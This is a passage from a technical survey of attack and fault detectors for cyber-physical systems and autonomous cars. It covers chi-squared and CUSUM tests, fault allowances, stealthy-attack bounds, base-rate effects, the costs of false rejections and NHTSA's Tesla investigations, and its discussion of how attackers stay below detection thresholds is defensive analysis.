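Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, make the prediction with a Kalman filter, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the system's state and moves it part of the way towards each new reading. With $m$ sensors, the residual is a list of $m$ numbers, which they combine into one score:

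$$z_k = r_k^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, r_k$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation. The formula is the same as for the Mahalanobis distance, but applied to prediction errors instead of image features. In normal operation, $z_k$ averages $m$.

The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever $z_k$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. If the noise is Gaussian, $z_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, so the engineer can calculate the threshold for any false-alarm rate $A$. For two sensors, the calculation is simple:

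$$A = P(z_k > \alpha) = e^{-\alpha/2}, \qquad \alpha = -2 \ln A$$

A false-alarm rate of 10% requires a threshold of 4.61, and a rate of 1% requires 9.21. If two independent sensors are each off by two standard deviations, then $z_k = 2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, which triggers an alarm at the first threshold but not the second.

The chi-squared test considers each moment separately, so it misses small errors that persist. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds the scores up over time, after subtracting a constant $b$ from each:

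$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then resets the sum to zero. The constant $b$ must be larger than $m$, or the sum keeps growing even when nothing is wrong.

There is no simple formula for $\tau$, so Murguia and Ruths divide the range of $S_k$ into small steps and calculate the probability of moving from each step to every other. From this they get the average number of readings until a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is one divided by that number. They adjust $\tau$ until the rate is what they want. The table gives their thresholds for a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and the false-alarm rates they measured.

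| $b$ | $\tau$ for a 10% target | Measured rate | $\tau$ for a 2% target | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 3.96 | 9.0% | 12.32 | 2.0% |
| 3.45 | 3.37 | 8.9% | 10.03 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 4.10 | 2.0% |

Suppose an attacker keeps $z_k$ at 6 in this reactor. The chi-squared threshold for three sensors and a 2% false-alarm rate is 9.84, so that test never raises an alarm. The CUSUM test with $b = 3.15$ adds 2.85 per reading and passes its threshold of 12.32 on the fifth reading.

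Neither test separates faults from attacks. Murguia and Ruths write the corrupted reading as the true one plus a term $\delta_k$, which stands for "sensor attacks/faults", and both tests only decide whether $\delta_k$ is zero. The tests' target false-alarm rate accounts only for ordinary Gaussian noise. A car with a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate would have a much higher alarm rate if it often drove through tunnels or rain.

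### Allowing each sensor a few faults

Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, try to tell faults from attacks by how often a sensor is wrong. They give each sensor $i$ a fault model $(\varepsilon_i, e_i, w_i)$. A reading is faulty if it is more than $\varepsilon_i$ from the true value, and a healthy sensor gives at most $e_i$ faulty readings in any $w_i$ consecutive ones. They treat a sensor that exceeds this limit as attacked.

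Suppose a healthy sensor gives faulty readings 5% of the time, independently of one another, and its fault model allows 3 in 10. The chance that a window of ten readings contains four or more faults is

$$\sum_{j=4}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\; 0.95^{\,10-j} \approx 0.001$$

So the detector would flag the sensor in about 0.1% of windows. At ten readings a second, a new window ends every tenth of a second. Flagged windows tend to cluster because neighbouring windows share most of their readings, but the sensor would still exceed its allowance about once every five minutes. Park and colleagues count a sensor as attacked if this happens even once while the system is running.

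In practice, the detector doesn't know the true value, so it can't count a sensor's faults directly. Park and colleagues compare sensors in pairs instead. If two sensors measure the same quantity and

$$|y_i - y_j| > \varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_j$$

then at least one of them is faulty, because the true value can't be within range of both. For example, if a car's wheel sensor is accurate to 1 km/h and its GPS speed to 2 km/h, then readings of 50 and 54 km/h can't both be right. If a pair disagrees like this more than $e_i + e_j$ times within the shorter of their two windows, at least one sensor must have exceeded its allowance.

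With an allowance of 3 in 10 for each sensor, the detector raises an alarm at the seventh disagreement in ten readings. Two healthy sensors with independent 5% fault rates would cause such an alarm at most about once every six hours, instead of every five minutes. To identify which sensor is under attack, the detector needs more sensors and a limit on how many an attacker controls. If the GPS conflicts with both the wheel sensor and the inertial sensor, and at most one of the three is under attack, the GPS must be the one.

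Park and colleagues compare their detector with an older method, which computes a range that must contain the true value and flags a sensor as attacked if its reading lies entirely outside that range. In their example, three sensors each give one wrong reading at different times. The older method flags all three, although each stays within its allowance of one fault in three readings. Park and colleagues prove that their own detector never raises a false alarm if the fault models are correct. But if faults are random, no allowance smaller than the whole window is strictly correct, because some window will eventually contain more faults than the allowance.

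### Bursts and imitation

Real faults often come in bursts. Suppose a GPS receiver also has a 5% fault rate, but its faults all come in runs of 50, one run in every 1,000 readings, as they might on a road with short tunnels. Then 5.3% of windows contain at least four faults, about fifty times as many as with independent faults.

A longer window would tolerate the tunnels, but it would also help an attacker. A tunnel that takes a minute to drive through causes 600 faulty readings, so the fault model might allow 600 in every 6,000. An attacker could then control the GPS for one minute out of every ten without exceeding that limit.

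The allowance could also depend on the situation. *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2016) considers systems with several operating modes, which a fault model with fixed parameters fits poorly. A detector could allow for more GPS faults when a car's map shows that it is in a tunnel, but an attacker can use the same map and wait until the car is in the tunnel to attack.

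Even without bursts, an attacker can falsify 3 readings in 10 and stay within the allowance. Under the pairwise test, the attacker can falsify 6 in 10 without exceeding the limit on disagreements if the other sensor has no faults. The fault model limits how often readings may be wrong, but not by how much. A few false readings may do little harm in a system that averages many, but one false frame can be enough to affect the sign readers described earlier, which store a sign as soon as they detect it. An attacker can also falsify every reading indefinitely by keeping each one within $\varepsilon_i$ of the truth, since such readings do not count as faulty.

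Park and colleagues leave attacks within the fault model for future work, a limitation that Ahmed and colleagues also criticize. Park and colleagues' detector does flag a cut sensor wire, because the cut makes nearly every reading wrong and so exceeds the allowance. Ahmed and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the method can't detect permanent faults or attacks, for which they give a cut wire as an example. But the detector reports the cut wire as an attack, because Park and colleagues define permanent faults and attacks in the same way. They reason that a system should stop using a permanently broken sensor anyway. That makes sense for choosing which speed reading a car should use, but it doesn't help a plant manager decide whether to call an electrician or shut the plant down.

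### When the data can separate faults from attacks

Counting faults only works if attackers cause more of them than nature does. A different approach is to look at how a disturbance affects the system. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, study attackers who forge the commands to actuators, the motors and valves that act on a system. They describe the system by

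$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + \eta$$

where $x$ is the system's state, such as its temperatures and pressures, $u$ is the list of commands, and $\eta$ is an unexplained influence. Forged commands $\alpha$ enter the system in the same place as real ones, so an attack has the form $\eta = B\alpha$. A fault $f$ has the form $\eta = Ef$, where engineers work out the matrix $E$ by studying how the components fail.

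Roy and Dey estimate $\eta$ from the measurements and compare its distance from all possible attacks, $\mathcal{R}(B)$, with its distance from all possible faults, $\mathcal{R}(E)$:

$$M(\eta) = \mathrm{dist}\big(\eta, \mathcal{R}(B)\big) - \mathrm{dist}\big(\eta, \mathcal{R}(E)\big)$$

A negative value indicates an attack and a positive value a fault. If $M$ is zero, the method can't distinguish them.

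In the simulated example, attacks push the system in the direction $(3, 2)$ and faults push it in the direction $(2, 5)$. Suppose the estimate of $\eta$ is $(3.1, 2.2)$. This estimate is 0.11 from the line of possible attacks and 2.06 from the line of possible faults, so $M = -1.95$ and the disturbance is probably an attack.

An attacker can imitate a fault perfectly if, and only if, some forged command $\alpha$ satisfies $B\alpha = Ef$. Roy and Dey give the formula $\alpha = B^{\dagger} E f$ for this attack, where $B^{\dagger}$ is the generalized inverse of $B$, but the formula only gives the attack closest to the fault. In their example, the attack and fault lines meet only at zero. The attack from the formula still lies exactly on the attack line, so their test would identify it correctly.

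The effects of faults and attacks will often overlap, though. A motor that loses 10% of its power has the same effect as an attacker who reduces every command by 10%. Both disturbances enter through the motor, so $M$ is zero for both. Roy and Dey also assume that faults and attacks never happen together, that sensors measure every part of the state, and that nobody has tampered with those sensors.

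A sensor fault and an attack can usually produce identical readings. A GPS position 20 metres too far east looks the same whether a building reflected the signal or an attacker sent a false one. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar case with a small racing car that steers by LiDAR. Metal surfaces reflected the laser pulses away, so the car's scans showed gaps where there were walls, and it crashed less often when the researchers covered those surfaces. Waite and colleagues call this "adversarial noise" because it is sudden and large, although no attacker was involved. Someone who put up a metal sheet to make the car crash would produce the same kind of scan.

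### Where the tampering happens

A fault and an attack that produce the same numbers may enter the system in different places. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a plant that exchanges data with a distant control centre over a network, with one filter at the plant and a similar one at the control centre. A broken sensor sends the same wrong reading to both filters, so their estimates agree. If an attacker changes the reading on the network, only the control centre receives the false value, so the estimates differ.

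To compare the estimates, the plant needs the control centre to send its estimate over the network, where an attacker could alter it too. The method therefore assumes that the attacker can't reach every channel. Under that assumption and some conditions on the system, Taheri and colleagues derive four residuals, one each for actuator attacks, sensor attacks, actuator faults and sensor faults. Each residual responds only to its own type of problem.

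Taheri and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Hoehn and Zhang, which changes the commands in a periodic pattern so that an attacker's knowledge of the system is no longer accurate. In the simulation, an actuator developed a fault after five seconds and nobody attacked the system. The earlier method's attack residual rose, falsely indicating an attack. The filters of Taheri and colleagues correctly reported an actuator fault.

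In 100 simulated runs, their method detected 95% to 96% of actuator attacks and 92% to 93% of actuator faults, even when other faults and attacks happened at the same time. It detected 99% of sensor attacks in most combinations, but only 90% when all four kinds of problem occurred together. They don't report how often a fault raised the attack residual or an attack raised the fault residual, which are the errors that matter most here. When they deliberately broke one of the conditions in their proof, an attacker could remove all trace of an attack from the residual.

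The method also detects tampering only when it happens on the network. A false GPS signal or a sticker on a road sign affects the data before it reaches the plant's filter, so both filters receive the same false reading. The system would at best report a sensor fault.

Ahmed and colleagues likewise recommend looking for evidence outside the readings. Network traffic might show that someone intercepted a message, even if the reading in it looks like an ordinary fault. They also suggest adding virtual sensors, which exist only in software and can't wear out, so any strange value from one would have to come from an attack. Virtual sensors reveal an attack only if the attacker tampers with them.

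Ahmed and colleagues also suggest using cause and effect. If the valve that fills a tank fails, the flow sensor behind it is affected too, but a broken flow sensor doesn't affect the valve. An attacker who wants a false flow reading to look believable therefore has to falsify the valve's state as well, so a matching pair of false readings would suggest an attack. They also propose using duration, arguing that faults tend to be brief and abrupt while attackers need time to do damage. That seems less promising, since a dead column of pixels is permanent and a fake road sign needs to work for only a moment. All of these proposals come from an opinion paper that reports no test results.

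### Comparing a sensor with the others

An attacker who controls one sensor can make its readings look perfectly ordinary, for example by replaying yesterday's data. But yesterday's readings won't match what the other sensors are measuring today. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, in *Feature Shift Detection*, built a test on this. For each sensor $j$, it checks whether the distribution of its readings $x_j$, given the readings $x_{-j}$ of all the other sensors, is the same in new data, $q$, as in clean data, $p$:

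$$q(x_j \mid x_{-j}) = p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$$

Suppose the readings of two thermometers have a correlation of 0.9, and we scale both to a standard deviation of 1. The best prediction of the first reading is 0.9 times the second, and the error normally has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. If an attacker replays old data on the first thermometer, its readings are no longer correlated with the second's. The standard deviation of the error rises to $\sqrt{1 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.35$, although the first thermometer's readings have the same distribution as before.

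The test works better when the sensors are closely related. Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors and measured the relationship by mutual information, which is how much the other sensors' readings reduce uncertainty about the attacked sensor's. At a value of 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 if they used natural logarithms, their test detected the attack and identified the right sensor in 96% of cases. At 0.01, a correlation of about 0.14 on the same assumption, it did so in 13%. A test applied to each sensor's readings separately detected almost none of these attacks.

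This test, like the batch test from Grosse and colleagues, needs many readings. For continuous monitoring, Kulinski and colleagues used windows of 200 to 1,000 readings, which would take a car 20 to 100 seconds to collect at ten readings a second. They assume that the attacker can't see or control the other sensors, but someone who controls several related sensors could change all their readings consistently.

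Benign changes can also alter the relationship between sensors, and Kulinski and colleagues found that this made the test nearly useless on real data. They tried it on records of household energy use, gas sensors in a home, and COVID-19 deaths in ten US states, and with the ordinary threshold it raised an alarm every time. They then set the threshold using clean data from different periods, to allow for natural change, and also tried a more flexible statistical model.

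| Data | Ordinary threshold | Threshold allowing for natural change | Same threshold, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy | 100% detected, 100% false alarms | 9% detected, 44% false alarms | 63% detected, 51% false alarms |
| Gas sensors | 100% detected, 100% false alarms | 2% detected, 18% false alarms | 5% detected, 16% false alarms |
| COVID-19 deaths | 100% detected, 100% false alarms | none detected | none detected |

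The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, assuming that half of the test cases contained an attack. Only the flexible model on the energy data did better than random guessing, and not by much. When Kulinski and colleagues shuffled the same data in time, which removes gradual natural changes but keeps the relationships between sensors, the second method detected 83% to 100% of attacks. Natural change was therefore the main obstacle. They conclude that telling a benign shift from an adversarial one is difficult, and sometimes impossible, without further assumptions.

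None of these experiments involved weather, but rain would probably cause the same trouble in a car. Suppose it rains 5% of the time, and the camera and the LiDAR are both faulty exactly when it rains. They are then faulty together 5% of the time. If their faults were independent, this would happen only 0.25% of the time. A detector that treats simultaneous faults as a sign of attack would therefore raise false alarms twenty times as often as a designer who assumed independence would expect.

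Rain can make a comparison between sensors fail in two ways. If the camera loses sight of a car ahead while the radar still detects it, the sensors disagree and the detector raises an alarm, although nobody has attacked either sensor. If the camera and the LiDAR both miss a pedestrian, the detector raises no alarm because they agree. The engineer could include rainy data when training the detector. But the sensors' readings are less closely related in rain, so the mutual information between them is lower and an attack is harder to detect.

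### Measuring the damage from an undetected attack

Since an attacker can often stay below the threshold, it makes sense to ask how much harm they can do there. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) point out that an attack on a computer system, such as an attempt to steal a file, usually either succeeds or fails. An attacker who falsifies a plant's sensors can instead choose how much damage to do, and may do less to stay hidden.

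Urbina and colleagues therefore propose evaluating a detector by the average time between false alarms and the largest deviation an attacker can cause without raising an alarm. They graph these two measures to compare a stateless test such as chi-squared, which checks each reading separately, with a stateful test such as CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across readings. The aim is to find a threshold that makes false alarms as rare as possible while preventing an undetected attacker from pushing the system into a dangerous state. These measures avoid a weakness of detection rates, which depend on the attacks the tester chose.

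In an invented example, a car has a single position sensor whose residual normally has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the car's filter moves its estimate by 20% of each residual. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chi-squared test allows residuals of up to 2.58 metres. An attacker who knows this can always report a position 2.58 metres ahead of the car's prediction. Each false reading moves the estimate forward by 0.52 metres, so at ten readings a second, the estimate is 52 metres off after ten seconds.

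A CUSUM test with $b = 1.1$ allows a lasting residual of $\sqrt{1.1} \approx 1.05$ metres. After one larger first step, the attacker can shift the estimate by only 0.21 metres per reading, or about 21 metres in ten seconds. The test slows the attacker but doesn't limit the final error.

An undetected attacker can cause only a limited error in the estimate if such errors fade by themselves, as they do in the chemical reactor that Murguia and Ruths simulated. They considered an attacker who knows everything about the system and controls all its sensors, and derived an upper bound on the lasting error under each test. The bound for the chi-squared test is $\sqrt{\alpha/b}$ times the bound for CUSUM. For two sensors, with $b$ close to 2 and a false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%, this ratio is between 1.5 and 2.1. Murguia and Ruths write that it is at least 2, but they seem to have left out the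 square root. If errors grow by themselves, as in an unstable system, an undetected attacker can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong under either test.

Making false alarms rarer lets an attacker cause larger residuals without detection, though the increase is surprisingly small if the noise is Gaussian. At ten readings a second, going from a false-alarm rate of 1% to one false alarm an hour makes false alarms 360 times rarer. For two sensors, this raises the chi-squared threshold from 9.21 to 20.98. The largest residual an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm grows with the square root of the threshold, so it rises by about 51%.

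But benign faults are often much more extreme than Gaussian noise. In the severe wireless interference that Yousefi and Debroy simulated, the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls only in proportion to $t^{-1.4}$. If a sensor's residuals behaved like that, making false alarms 360 times rarer would require a limit on the residual about $360^{1/1.4} \approx 67$ times higher. The attacker could then cause errors 67 times larger without raising an alarm.

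Urbina and colleagues' measure suits quantities such as position, speed and water level, which can be wrong by a little or a lot. It is harder to apply to a camera that reads road signs, because an attacker who gets past the detector can turn "stop" into "speed limit 45" in a single step.

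## What it costs to discard legitimate inputs

A low threshold can protect against an attack that does all its damage in one frame, but it also discards more legitimate frames. The harm depends on how rare attacks are, when the false alarms happen, and what the system does without the discarded frames.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Axelsson made the basic argument in 2000 about software that watches computer networks for intruders, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of overlooking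 how rare the disease is.

For a detector, let $\pi$ be the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are adversarial. With a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{adversarial} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is adversarial, or 3.6 an hour. At the rates Yousefi and Debroy measured on a clean link (94.5% detection, 0.4% false alarms), the detector would catch 3.4 adversarial frames an hour and discard 144 legitimate ones, so 1 alarm in 43 would be real. At the rates they measured on a noisy link (95.8% and 30.1%), it would still catch 3.4 adversarial frames an hour but discard about 10,800 legitimate ones, so 1 alarm in about 3,100 would be real.

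Even a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is probably far too high for a car. A fake sign that stays in view for two seconds takes up 20 frames, so the car would have to pass a new one every five and a half hours to reach that rate. If it passes one every 300 hours instead, the base rate is 1 in 540,000. The table shows the share of alarms that would be real at different base rates.

| Base rate | Clean-link error rates | Noisy-link error rates |
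|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 540,000 | 0.04% | 0.0006% |

The top row corresponds to a laboratory test with equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs, where even the noisy-link detector looks tolerable.

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a detector that caught every attack would raise that share from 1 in 43 to 1 in 41. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about $\pi D$, the base rate times the share of attacks caught. For the driver who meets one fake sign in 300 hours, that means one false alarm every 16 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this rate, a tester would need to run it on about 1.7 million legitimate frames without a false alarm.

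Researchers have often worked with much higher false-alarm rates. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that some earlier work on adversarial inputs set the rate at about 5%, which would mean discarding 1,800 legitimate frames an hour. Its own target is 0.1%, or 36 frames an hour, and it warns that practical use may require a lower rate.

Axelsson reached a similar conclusion for a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software catches both intrusions and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real, but if the rate is 1 in 1,000, only 2% are. The anomaly detectors he compared all had false-alarm rates at least ten times the limit he thought necessary. He acknowledges that his figures for traffic and intrusions are assumptions, but fairly large changes to them would not alter the conclusion.

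He also suspected that a major test of intrusion detectors had understated their false-alarm rates, because the ordinary traffic in the test was much like the traffic used to develop them. Testing a camera's detector only in dry daylight has the same flaw.

The per-frame calculation understates how informative alarms could be, because a fake sign produces a run of adversarial frames. Twenty flagged frames in a row would be strong evidence of an attack if false alarms occurred independently, but they don't, because rain also produces long runs of flagged frames.

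### When the lost frames come together

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the car loses 14.4 seconds of video an hour. If the lost frames are spread evenly, it loses one every 25 seconds and, at 30 metres a second, travels 3 metres in the tenth of a second before the next frame arrives. If the frames are all lost consecutively, because of glare at the end of a tunnel, the car travels about 430 metres without a usable frame.

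The difference between independent and clustered false alarms is larger when the detector wrongly flags 30.1% of frames. If the false alarms were independent, the car would lose ten frames in a row only about once every six and a half hours. But a rainstorm that made the detector flag every frame for 18 minutes would produce the same hourly average, and the car, at the same speed, would travel 32 kilometres without usable camera images.

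A long-run average also hides how much worse the detector is in bad weather. Suppose it rains during 5% of a car's driving time, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 30.1% in rain and 0.4% otherwise. The overall rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.301 + 0.95 \times 0.004 \approx 1.9\%$$

and about 80% of the false alarms happen in the rain. An engineer who reports that the detector passes 98% of legitimate frames is right on average, but in the rain it passes only 70%.

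Bad weather is also when the frames are most valuable. Stopping distances are longer on a wet road, so the car needs to detect obstacles earlier. If it falls back on handing control to the driver, it does so when the driver's view is poor too. The car may have other sensors, but fog, for example, also shortens the range of a LiDAR.

The network would have misread some of the discarded frames anyway, so losing those does no harm. But even the severe interference that Yousefi and Debroy simulated caused only about 2 extra errors per 100 noisy inputs, so rejecting every noisy input would bring little benefit.

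### Alarms that people ignore

If a person has to respond to the alarms, frequent false ones can make the detector useless even when it catches the attacks. When Axelsson wrote his paper, no experiments had tested how many false alarms a network's security officer would tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took these to mean that by the time half of all alarms are false, most operators treat every alarm with extreme scepticism. In the camera example with the clean-link error rates, 42 alarms in 43 are false.

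Axelsson believed that the share of alarms that are false matters even when there are few enough alarms to investigate them all. An officer who gets three alarms a day can check each one, but may stop bothering after a month in which none was real. This is a plausible extension of the industrial studies, though he had no direct evidence for it and called for more research.

Ignoring an alarm is sometimes reasonable. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that because hackers are such a small share of a system's users, someone who sets off an alarm may still be more likely to be an ordinary user. Acting on every alarm is therefore expensive, although a detector is worthless if all its alarms are ignored.

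Attackers can take advantage of false alarms. Axelsson cites security advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get around a building's alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react. Similarly, someone attacking a camera could wait for rain, when the attack may still trigger the detector but so do many harmless frames. Attacks can also succeed more often in noisy pictures, as Kumar and Agarwal found with adversarial patches.

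In a car, drivers and engineers would be the ones who start ignoring alarms, rather than security staff. A driver may turn off a feature that keeps interrupting, and a manufacturer that receives complaints may raise the alarm threshold for every car it has sold. That may be the right decision, but it also lets more attacks through, including in cars whose drivers never complained.

### Attacks that aim for a rejection

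So far, the false alarms have been accidents. An attacker can also cause rejections on purpose, and this is usually easier than evading the detector. The altered input $x'$ only needs to satisfy

$$s(x') > \tau$$

The network can still label the input correctly. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the network or a long computation, because mud, a bright lamp or a spray bottle may be enough.

Suppose a car uses the last speed limit it read whenever its detector flags a frame. The car passes a 65 mph sign and later approaches a 25 mph sign that an attacker has marked with a strange pattern. The network could read the sign despite the pattern, but the detector correctly flags every frame as adversarial, so the car continues to use the 65 mph limit, as it would if the attacker had hidden the sign.

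Under Tramèr's definition of a robust detector, this is a success because the detector rejected an altered input. That makes sense if rejection is harmless, as when a website can ask someone to upload a photograph again, but a car that has driven past a 25 mph sign can't capture another image of it.

If the car instead slows down or hands control to the driver after a rejection, the attacker can choose where this happens, such as a difficult junction for a handover.

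An attacker could also cause false alarms for weeks, wait for the owner to disable the detector, and then try to fool the network. Axelsson expected that as intrusion detectors became more common, attackers would target them, either to evade them or to make them ineffective in some other way.

The detector doesn't cause every such failure, since someone who covers a lens with paint disables the camera whether or not the car has a detector. The detector adds risk when it rejects inputs that the network could have used. A lower threshold increases this risk, because a smaller change can push a legitimate frame over it.

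### Uneven rejection

Rejection can also affect some groups of people more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that give no answer when their confidence score is below a threshold. Detectors of adversarial inputs, which the paper does not study, also discard inputs by comparing a score with a threshold.

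For a classifier with two labels, they compute the confidence from the probability $\hat{p}$ that it gives to its chosen label:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, and a probability of 0.88 gives a confidence of about 1. The margin $m$ is the confidence if the label is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. If the classifier rejects every input with a confidence below $c$, its accuracy on the rest is

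$$\frac{P(m \ge c)}{P(m \ge c) + P(m \le -c)}$$

Rejection improves accuracy only if it removes a larger proportion of the wrong answers than of the right ones. It fails to do this for groups on which the classifier is often confidently wrong.

In a hypothetical example, one group makes up 95% of the inputs, and its margins are normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The other group makes up 5%, and its margins have the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.25. The classifier rejects inputs with a confidence below 1.

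| Group | Accuracy with no rejection | Accuracy with rejection | Coverage with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Smaller group | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Everyone | 82% | 94% | 51% |

Average accuracy rises by 12 points, but the classifier rejects two-thirds of the smaller group's inputs and is less accurate than before on the rest. With normally distributed margins, rejection raises accuracy for any group that the classifier already labels correctly more than half the time and lowers it for any group below that. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, for symmetric distributions, whether accuracy steadily rises or falls as the classifier rejects more inputs depends only on the accuracy without rejection and on a technical condition on the distribution's shape.

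Further tests used real networks on five datasets of images and text. In each dataset, networks tend to rely on a clue that usually goes with the right answer but sometimes doesn't. As the networks rejected more inputs, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the results were much less favourable for the group with the lowest initial accuracy.

When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities and gender was the misleading clue, rejecting more inputs lowered the worst-off group's accuracy. In a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of the inputs raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

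In one collection of chest X-rays, the task was to find fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet. Rejecting more X-rays sometimes raised accuracy for the worst-off group and sometimes lowered it.

Jones and colleagues also compared each network with a hypothetical one that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but rejected inputs without regard to group. The worst-off group did substantially better under the hypothetical network, so the unevenness did not come from answering fewer questions alone. When they trained networks to be about equally accurate for every group, rejection improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires knowing each training example's group, and engineers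 often don't have that information.

An anomaly detector could also treat groups unevenly for a simpler reason, which is that people or places that are rare in its normal data may get more false alarms. The false-alarm rate also depends on where and when someone drives. With the rain and dry-weather rates used above, and the same car and threshold, a driver who spends 5% of the time in rain has an overall false-alarm rate of 1.9%, while one who spends 40% has a rate of 12.3%.

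Filters on text sent to language models cause similar problems, though a false alarm there means refusing a harmless request. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a service that received a million harmless requests a day would refuse 4,000 of them. It would also have to run the filter on every request, so the computation needed depends on total traffic, however rare attacks are. Uneven rejection can affect text as well. In one of the datasets that Jones and colleagues used, the network had to sort online comments into toxic and harmless, and the misleading clue was whether a comment mentioned Christianity. Rejecting more of the uncertain comments sometimes improved accuracy for the worst-off group and sometimes reduced it.

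### Braking for no visible reason

Two US investigations of Tesla cars provide evidence from real roads about unnecessary reactions and missing warnings. They concern cars that misjudged what was in front of them or failed to detect that their cameras' view was impaired. Neither investigation involved an attack or a detector of adversarial inputs.

In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating complaints that Teslas were braking for no reason while controlling their own speed, which drivers call phantom braking. The inquiry covered an estimated 416,000 cars when it opened (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022) and 695,000 by the end.

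The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or roughly one for every 27 cars. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many of the incidents happened in sunshine on roads with shadows across them, so the problem was not mainly rain or darkness.

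When a car loses 15 mph in two seconds, a following car that keeps its speed gets about 7 metres closer, and then another 7 metres closer every second. NHTSA nevertheless identified no collisions and found that the braking did not reduce the distance to the following car enough to cause one. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop.

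Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency announced the decision on July 2. The agency added that closing the inquiry did not mean the cars had no safety defect.

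The hazard was low partly because a driver could see that the road was clear and press the accelerator. A car without a driver would need some other way to recognise its mistake. A more drastic reaction could also be much more dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that reportedly stopped dead on freeways before the impacts, while Tesla's driver-assistance software was active. Those crashes would count as harmful false alarms only if the software stopped the cars without good reason.

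### Warnings that came late or not at all

The second investigation concerns a system more like a run-time detector. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision, using only cameras to monitor the road. Tesla began removing radar from this role in mid-2021 and added a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

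On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, it found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants, which NHTSA described in a later letter as fog and dust. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

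The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. That could mean anything from giving an earlier warning to preventing the crash. In the other six crashes, the update would apparently have made no difference.

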